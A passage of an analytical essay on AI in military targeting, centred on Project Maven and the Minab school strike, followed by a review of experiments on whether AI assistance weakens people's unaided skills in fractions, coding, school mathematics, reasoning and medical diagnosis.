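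Maven is a decision-support system, so people still approve the strikes. According to the Post, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

### The pace of the campaign

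According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Centcom used Maven and Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Project Maven has since said it can handle 5,000 in a day.

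Before the war, Maven's supporters had also stressed how few people it needed. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match the targeting work of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison came from exercises and measured output, not how carefully the 20 people could check each target.

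Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If an analyst needs half an hour to check one target properly, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours of work, or 25 hours for each member of a 20-person team. Keeping up with 1,000 an hour would require 500 people checking continuously.

Many of the Iranian targets had been on American lists for years, and planners had months or longer to check them. A fast first day of strikes therefore doesn't prove that the checks were rushed. But any checking had to be finished before the attack, because there would be little time to review the list once the strikes began.

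### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images examined by the Post show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

The attack came in the first few hours of the war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. President Donald Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. But munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a nearby building, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

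Iranian state media at first reported at least 175 deaths and later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had been killed. Just Security puts the total at 165 or more, while Kane and Chaudhry give 156, including 120 children.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each one has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. At Minab, that was probably either the DIA itself or Centcom's intelligence staff. Neither corrected the record, although they appear to have had several chances:

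| When | Chance to find the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | New walls, entrances and a play area appeared in satellite images | The school stayed in the database as a military site |
| 2019 | An analyst noted that the site had changed | The note never reached the target database |
| Later reviews | Staff reviewed the building several times | They kept it as a target |
| Before the war | Warnings in the targeting software said that intelligence was out of date | Commanders reportedly bypassed them |
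| Last day or two before the strike | Reviewers normally check targets again | They did not remove the school |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

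Old images only partly explain the strike. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years, so either nobody looked closely at the images or nobody understood what the changes meant.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report based on three anonymous sources. The sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders went ahead without doing so for reasons of "expediency". They said this failure to recheck contributed directly to the strike.

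American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the school.

### An investigation the Pentagon has held back

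Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the strike was probably American, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had reached the same preliminary conclusion and that outdated targeting data might be to blame. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. A US official expected it to take months and to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026).

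Members of Congress say the investigating officer, who came from outside Centcom, submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026).

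Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years.

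In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report to be published before the 3 November elections. It had reportedly been almost finished for months.

Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame another office. They disagree on what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Other accounts describe it as part of the naval base.

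### Whether better AI would have caught the mistake

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built and maintained the target list. The compound was a "deliberate target", meaning one the military selects in advance, and had probably been on a list for a long time. They said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so AI would have had little to do with adding a fixed naval base to the list. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been listed.

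On this view, AI could have saved the school. Software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and detect a new wall. An internet search could also have helped, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want computers to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person to review.

The argument about the mistake's origin is fairly convincing, because the incorrect record seems to predate Maven's use of language models. But AI may still have contributed to the strike, because Maven ranked targets for the campaign and may have given higher priority to a target based on that record. The published reports do not show whether it did.

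It is also uncertain whether more AI would have prevented the strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have requested a computer comparison of the images only if they had already noticed something wrong. Running the comparison on every target would remove that weakness, but someone would still have to act on the results. If the software flagged one target in ten, analysts would have to investigate 100 targets from a list of 1,000. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software already contained warnings about old intelligence, and commanders overrode them.

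### Whether the pace left too little time to check

Critics focus on why nobody caught the mistake in time. Three people familiar with the military's procedures told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the campaign was so large and fast. Another said the volume of targets passing through the database could have overwhelmed the staff. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

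Witnesses made a broader version of this criticism to Congress on 16 September, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer can approve a target without having had time to check whether it is the right one. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine.

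The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that the strike broke those laws and was more than "a blameless mistake". Haste would be a weak defence if the attacker had chosen the date of the attack and the length of the target list.

Kane and Chaudhry's example of rushed review comes from Gaza. They cite the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that a system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Israeli officers estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Israel's military disputes parts of this account. If it is accurate, Lavender is a much clearer case of time pressure than Minab, because nobody has reported how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target.

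Time pressure could explain only part of what happened at Minab. The record went uncorrected for about a decade, and for most of that time there was no war to prepare for. The school was hit in the first few hours of the bombing and planners had already chosen it, so any harmful rush must have come before the bombing, when they were completing the target list.

AI may have added to that rush by making a longer list practical. Without it, commanders might have prepared 500 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, and the school might or might not have been among them. They might also have been just as hurried with the shorter list. The two readings are compatible, since people left a mistake in an old database and the push to prepare a very large number of targets may have taken away their last chance to find it.

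### Why Minab is not evidence of deskilling

The reports on Minab don't measure anyone's skill, and nobody has published a test of how well Centcom's analysts checked targets before they had Maven or how well they do it now without it. The 2019 note suggests that at least one analyst could do the job, since that person saw that the site had changed. The information got lost because two computer systems were not connected.

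Automation bias doesn't fit the reported facts very well either. In CNN's account, commanders disregarded a correct warning from the software and relied on old information that people had compiled. This looks more like a failure to verify that information, and time pressure is one likely reason.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, describes a loss of expertise. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career during two decades when the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. But Maven was only getting started then, so it cannot have caused the shortage. If anything, a shortage of trained people makes software like Maven more attractive. Shanahan still blamed the command for Minab and said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

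A fairly simple test could separate these problems. Examiners could give targeting staff two similar sets of old records, each including some for sites that have since become schools or clinics. The staff would check one set without Maven and with plenty of time, and the other with Maven at wartime speed. Repeating the test every year would show whether their unaided performance was declining.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

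In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, examined Somalia, one of the first places the US military used Maven. The group found that civilian harm there increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it, although supporters of AI targeting often argue that it will make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians.

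According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on, Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Engineers had trained its software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

The finding is weak evidence that Maven caused the harm. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes were planned with Maven, so Airwars cannot compare them with the others. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for attacks in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Doubling the number of strikes would be expected to double civilian deaths even if each strike was as careful as before. A fairer test would compare harm per strike for similar targets under the same rules.

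The analysis is more useful as a challenge to the claim that AI has already made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian harm, its supporters would probably have some evidence of it after almost nine years. But the secrecy that prevents Airwars from proving that Maven did damage also makes any benefit hard to detect.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which better detection may have led to a bad decision. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, people misjudged who was in a vehicle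 that the software had correctly detected.

### Probasco's warning about the wider military

Probasco, who had reported on Maven's small staffing needs and helped write the earlier comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews, addressed AI's effects on military decision-making more generally in *Foreign Affairs* on 20 August 2026. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) summarises her essay. As the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training, she is concerned that relying on AI while cutting staff could leave the military without enough good judgment of its own.

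Staff cuts remove expertise immediately, and heavier use of AI could gradually deskill the people who stay. Newcomers could be affected most, because a targeting cell that needs 20 people instead of 2,000 has far fewer jobs in which young officers can learn the work. They could end up never acquiring the skills at all (never-skilling).

Several offices that check the military's work have lost staff. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials said the centre was prevented from investigating the Minab strike. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office responsible for the safe use of AI began improving its tests this spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office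 order.

These cuts make Probasco's concern more plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone's judgment has got worse. They mostly affect people who test systems or investigate harm, rather than the officers who choose targets, so their more immediate effect is to make any decline in judgment harder to detect.

### What the Pentagon monitors

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users' skills sharp or even tracking how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat thought the rush to deploy the models might be the reason. The official also said the pressure to find new targets grows after the first two weeks of a war, once forces have worked through their initial list. Checks on targets could therefore get worse as a war goes on.

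Admiral Pierre Vandier, who is in charge of modernising NATO's forces, told Defense One that people use their brains differently the more they use AI. He said they must remain able to criticise what it gives them, but did not describe how to measure whether they can.

Even Maven's accuracy is poorly documented. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved greatly since then, so these figures may be badly out of date, but the Pentagon has published no newer ones. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct.

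Accepting most of Maven's suggestions is sensible if it now makes fewer mistakes than analysts do, but dangerous if it still makes more. An Anthropic official expressed a similar worry about Claude, telling Defense One that the company had not confirmed that the model was reliable enough for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it.

The military is adopting new models faster than it tests them. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to start using leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Congress has authorised a place to test them, a team to evaluate them and a committee to oversee them, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

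They recommend comparing each new model with human analysts on real classified data, and running experiments that measure how closely people check its suggestions at wartime speed. Some of this should require few new systems. For example, the Pentagon could record how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one, then see whether the checks get shorter as a campaign continues. These records would reveal time pressure and perhaps complacency, but not deskilling.

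## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested students, programmers and online volunteers by giving some of them an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing their unaided work with that of people who never had it. Nobody has published a test of targeting staff with Maven switched off.

### What random assignment adds

Random assignment deals with two problems in the field studies. People who rely on automation may differ from those who don't, and other things may change when the automation arrives. With random assignment, the group that gets the AI and the group that doesn't should start out about equally skilled and motivated, apart from chance differences that tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Both groups also do the same tasks over the same period. Any later difference in their unaided scores is a direct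 estimate of Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

However, random assignment protects only the comparison that the researchers randomised. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign access to AI and then let people choose whether to ask it for a hint, a full answer or nothing. Fan puts such experiments in a separate tier because participants choose how to use the AI. Comparing people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints has the same weakness as a field study.

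### Fractions and reading after ten minutes with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, up to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with five questions before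 the AI was removed and three after. Sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten.

While they had it, the AI users solved more problems and skipped fewer. Afterwards they did worse on both measures:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: after AI / never had AI | Difference in standard deviations |
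|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. The rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. About 12% of each group dropped out, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is the better estimate for fractions.

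Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up, because wrong answers carried no penalty. Even if the AI users could have solved every extra problem they skipped, those skips would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest could come from weaker skills, or from people who typed an answer without trying very hard.

This is more likely to reflect recent practice than deskilling. The people without AI had just brushed up on fractions by working through a dozen of them, while many of the AI users had not. All the participants were adults who had learned fractions years earlier and would hardly have lost the skill in ten minutes.

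### Learning something new

The harm seems larger when people are learning material for the first time. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the programming language Python at least once a week. Most worked as developers. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. Shen did the work in an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works for the company, which sells AI coding tools, so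 the finding went against their commercial interest.

The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The group without AI scored higher, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task and so got through less of the material.

The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. The typical person without AI hit three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user hit one. Shen and Tamkin think that struggling with these errors taught the first group how Trio works. If so, AI would weaken the skill that programmers need for checking code written by AI.

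*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions.

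Students with GPT Base got 48% higher grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower grades in a later exam where nobody had AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI had averaged 50 points on both, the GPT Base group would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor avoided most of the loss in exam grades.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would not have noticed either.

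Both experiments measured how much people learned, so they are evidence of never-skilling on a small scale. Neither tested whether AI makes people lose what they already knew. Other coding experiments have also been less discouraging than Shen and Tamkin's. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI made programmers more productive and had no significant effect on their learning.

### Whether the way people use AI changes the effect

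In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. After the AI was taken away, this group solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI (77%).

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted them into six patterns:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score |
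|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

These differences are large, but in both experiments the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than people who never had access to it. Both groups had practised alone, so the most likely reason is that people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or keener to solve them. The test at the start had not revealed this, probably because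 it contained only three easy problems.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant avoid this problem. The best example is the one at the Turkish school, where students whose assistant gave hints did better in the exam than students whose assistant could give them solutions.

The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the price of help. Its 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly set the price of a request at 0.1 or 0.18 points, worth about 1.5 or 2.7 cents of the participant's bonus.

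People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, and people with expensive help 3.3 times. When they worked alone again, all the groups were equally accurate, but those who had had cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for people who never had AI. Because people were randomly assigned a price, this comparison is much more trustworthy than the one between people who asked for help and people who didn't.

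Cheap help seems to have slowed learning but not reversed it. Between the first phase and the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The largest difference, between the groups with no AI and cheap help, passed only a lenient statistical test. The people who worked longest on their own before asking for help improved most, but they chose when to ask, so working alone for longer may not have caused the improvement.

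Maier and colleagues tried to change people's behaviour without restricting the AI. In August 2026 they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test alone. Some practised without AI. The rest had an assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some of those with the assistant got a short note on how much of the work they had left to the AI, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in their understanding next time. Others earned more points if they used less help.

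| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the two feedback groups combined, feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test question by about half. The evidence for better test scores is fairly thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33 and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. After getting one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% of the time for people with feedback. The points reduced how often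 people consulted the AI but did not improve their scores.

People who had the AI without any feedback did not score significantly lower either, perhaps because they had to ask for a full answer and fewer than 40% of them ever did. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss, so its three-point gap does not contradict the six-point gap that Liu and colleagues found.

Studying with AI can even increase what people know once they no longer have it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 people study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile if scores follow a bell curve. A smaller gain remained a week later.

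The AI group was more likely to break the rules during the first test, but excluding rule-breakers still left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them. Fan notes that people who had asked the AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had asked it to write text lost them, though here too participants chose their own approach.

The randomised comparisons give fairly good evidence that the design of an assistant matters, with the strongest results coming from Turkey. There is weaker evidence that an individual would learn more by asking better questions, although almost every experiment found some.

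### Following an assistant that is wrong

In the fraction and logic-puzzle experiments, the AI was always or nearly always right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, deliberately made theirs wrong about half the time. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

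In their first study, 359 people answered seven such questions. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others. People without the chatbot got 46% right. Those who could consult it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They used it on just over half the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it, at 77% compared with 65%.

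Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They argue that it goes further than automation bias because people stop reasoning altogether and adopt the machine's answer as their own. But their experiments recorded answers and confidence, and someone who thought briefly and was persuaded by the chatbot's explanation would have produced the same results, so the simpler label of automation bias fits the evidence well enough.

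Who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were both randomized, so the chatbot clearly caused the extra mistakes. Participants chose whether to consult it. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

A later study with 450 people tested whether incentives would make them more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without these incentives rejected 20%. They still got only 46% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a question they answered without it.

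These studies show no sign that a few minutes with a chatbot made people worse at reasoning. In the two later studies, participants answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot. Those working without a time limit or incentives got it right 47% and 42% of the time, about the same as the people in the first study who never had the chatbot (46%). This comparison is rough because the participants came from different groups.

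### Lost skill or lost motivation

A drop immediately after researchers remove the AI may have little to do with skill. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, and they had just lost the AI without warning. An annoyed participant might skip a problem they could have solved. Motivation can greatly affect such scores. In Shaw and Nave's last study, incentives and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42% to 64%, a bigger change than any drop Liu and colleagues found.

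In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the people without AI a sidebar and removed it at the same point. This rules out distraction from the sudden change in the screen, but not frustration at losing the AI, because the other group's sidebar held only test-taking tips or solutions they had already seen, and few people would have minded losing it.

A better check is to look at people who lose an assistant that had left most of the work to them. The GPT Tutor students in Turkey also lost their AI, but they largely avoided the harm. If losing an assistant were enough to lower exam grades, theirs should have fallen too. Students who only got hints may have had less to miss, but this is still the best evidence that the GPT Base group did poorly mostly because they had missed practice rather than because they were disappointed. Maier and colleagues' experiment gives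 weaker support for the same conclusion. Everyone with AI lost it before the test, and those who had received feedback did better.

Researchers can also tell people in advance that they will later have to work alone, and pay them for correct answers. Participants in the logic-puzzle experiment were warned and earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved in the last phase, but those who had received cheap help were still slower. Maier and colleagues also warned their participants but did not pay them according to their scores.

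Delaying the test is another safeguard against mistaking irritation for missing knowledge, because the irritation should pass within a week. Contractor and Reyes waited a week and found a gain. None of the experiments that found a loss on immediate tests repeated the test later, so nobody knows how long those losses last.

Cheating is harder to rule out. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. In an online experiment without such checks, secret AI use could hide a real loss or, if the comparison group does most of the cheating, exaggerate one.

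### How far the results apply to professionals

Most participants were students or members of the public doing short exercises. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were mostly working developers, but they were beginners with Trio and had no reason to remember it afterwards. The results therefore apply more directly to trainees, such as medical residents who start out with AI, than to radiologists with 20 years' experience.

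In terms of Krakauer's equation for partial disuse, these experiments show that people who hand work to AI often learn less from practice. They provide almost no evidence on how fast an established skill fades when someone uses AI for months.

The closest test of this involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The plan, registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, was for junior and senior lawyers to draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and to repeat the tasks after three months. Raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would judge the work. Riva and colleagues report that AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, however, mainly the seniors benefited from having had access to the tool, while the juniors showed no average gain.

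For the senior lawyers, this is the opposite of deskilling. They may have known enough to learn from the AI's drafts, though the study did not establish that. But the later task was marking up an existing draft, so it might not have revealed a decline in the ability to write one. Three months is also short compared with a legal career.

Outages of an AI assistant for customer-support agents provide another test. Riva and colleagues describe a company that gradually introduced an assistant to 5,172 agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour. During outages they kept part of this gain, which suggests that they had learned something from the AI's advice. The company did not randomly choose which agents got the assistant, and issues resolved per hour is a better measure of speed than of judgment. Still, the outages tested people in their real jobs rather than in the artificial conditions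 of a short experiment.

The best evidence from experienced professionals gives little support to the idea that their unaided work quickly gets worse once they start using AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that it does, but a change in patients could explain its result.

The findings on wrong advice probably carry over better to professionals. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes Shaw and Nave's results as having "significant implications for anyone managing people", though seven trick questions alone would be weak evidence for that claim. Professionals may resist bad advice better than students do, but in the breast-screening experiments, experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions or missed cancers that the AI had missed.

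Newer AI tools may have larger effects than the ones in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin's assistant only responded to questions, and some programmers spent several minutes working out what to ask, which may have helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which can complete a whole task with little human involvement. Many programmers already work this way, but no experiment described here has tested how agents affect learning.

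## Whether unaided skill is worth keeping, and what it costs

If AI agents can do whole tasks, it may not matter that the people who use them learn less. Most people now use calculators instead of long division and satellite navigation instead of maps, and would not want to go back. On this view, losing an unaided skill is a problem only if someone will need it, and the hours spent keeping it up could go to something more useful.

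Research on earlier tools partly supports this view. Besides the calculator studies, Margondai and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults in total, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people in good mental health use more technology. Margondai and colleagues also cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation lost spatial memory faster over three years. Many drivers would still accept that loss, because the device seldom fails and getting lost rarely does much harm.

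Generative AI could turn out differently from calculators, because a language model can also work out what to calculate, which people using calculators still had to do themselves. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with only early support.

### AI on its own against doctors

The objection is stronger where AI does better than the experts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

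The system works through a case in steps, as a doctor would. It simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their ideas as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

Margondai and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this comparison because the doctors, who averaged 20%, could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The new results partly answer that criticism. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), doctors without references scored 22%, so textbooks and internet searches closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap. But the doctors were still generalists working alone, and hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was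 a simulation and did not show whether patients would do better.

A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues raises a more awkward possibility, that doctors add little even when they have the AI's help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the set-up, in which 26 attending physicians and 24 residents each had an hour for up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as the usual references. Sánchez gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning:

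| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual references | 74% |
| Doctors with the usual references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was two points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

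A meta-analysis cited by Singh, Ghosh and Dai supports this result. It found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was better than the person. Today's models are far better than GPT-4. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, so the gap may keep growing without special effort.

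If these results hold for real patients, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually be wrong, and a doctor who works without it to stay in practice lowers some patients' chance of a correct diagnosis. Anyone who wants to preserve unaided skill has to show that the benefit outweighs that risk to patients.

### What skilled people are still needed for

One reason to keep unaided skills is that machines sometimes stop working. The US Navy used to teach its navigators celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time and consulting tables. The Navy largely stopped teaching this method once GPS could do the job far more accurately. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching it again, partly because an enemy could jam GPS or attack the computers that ships rely on.

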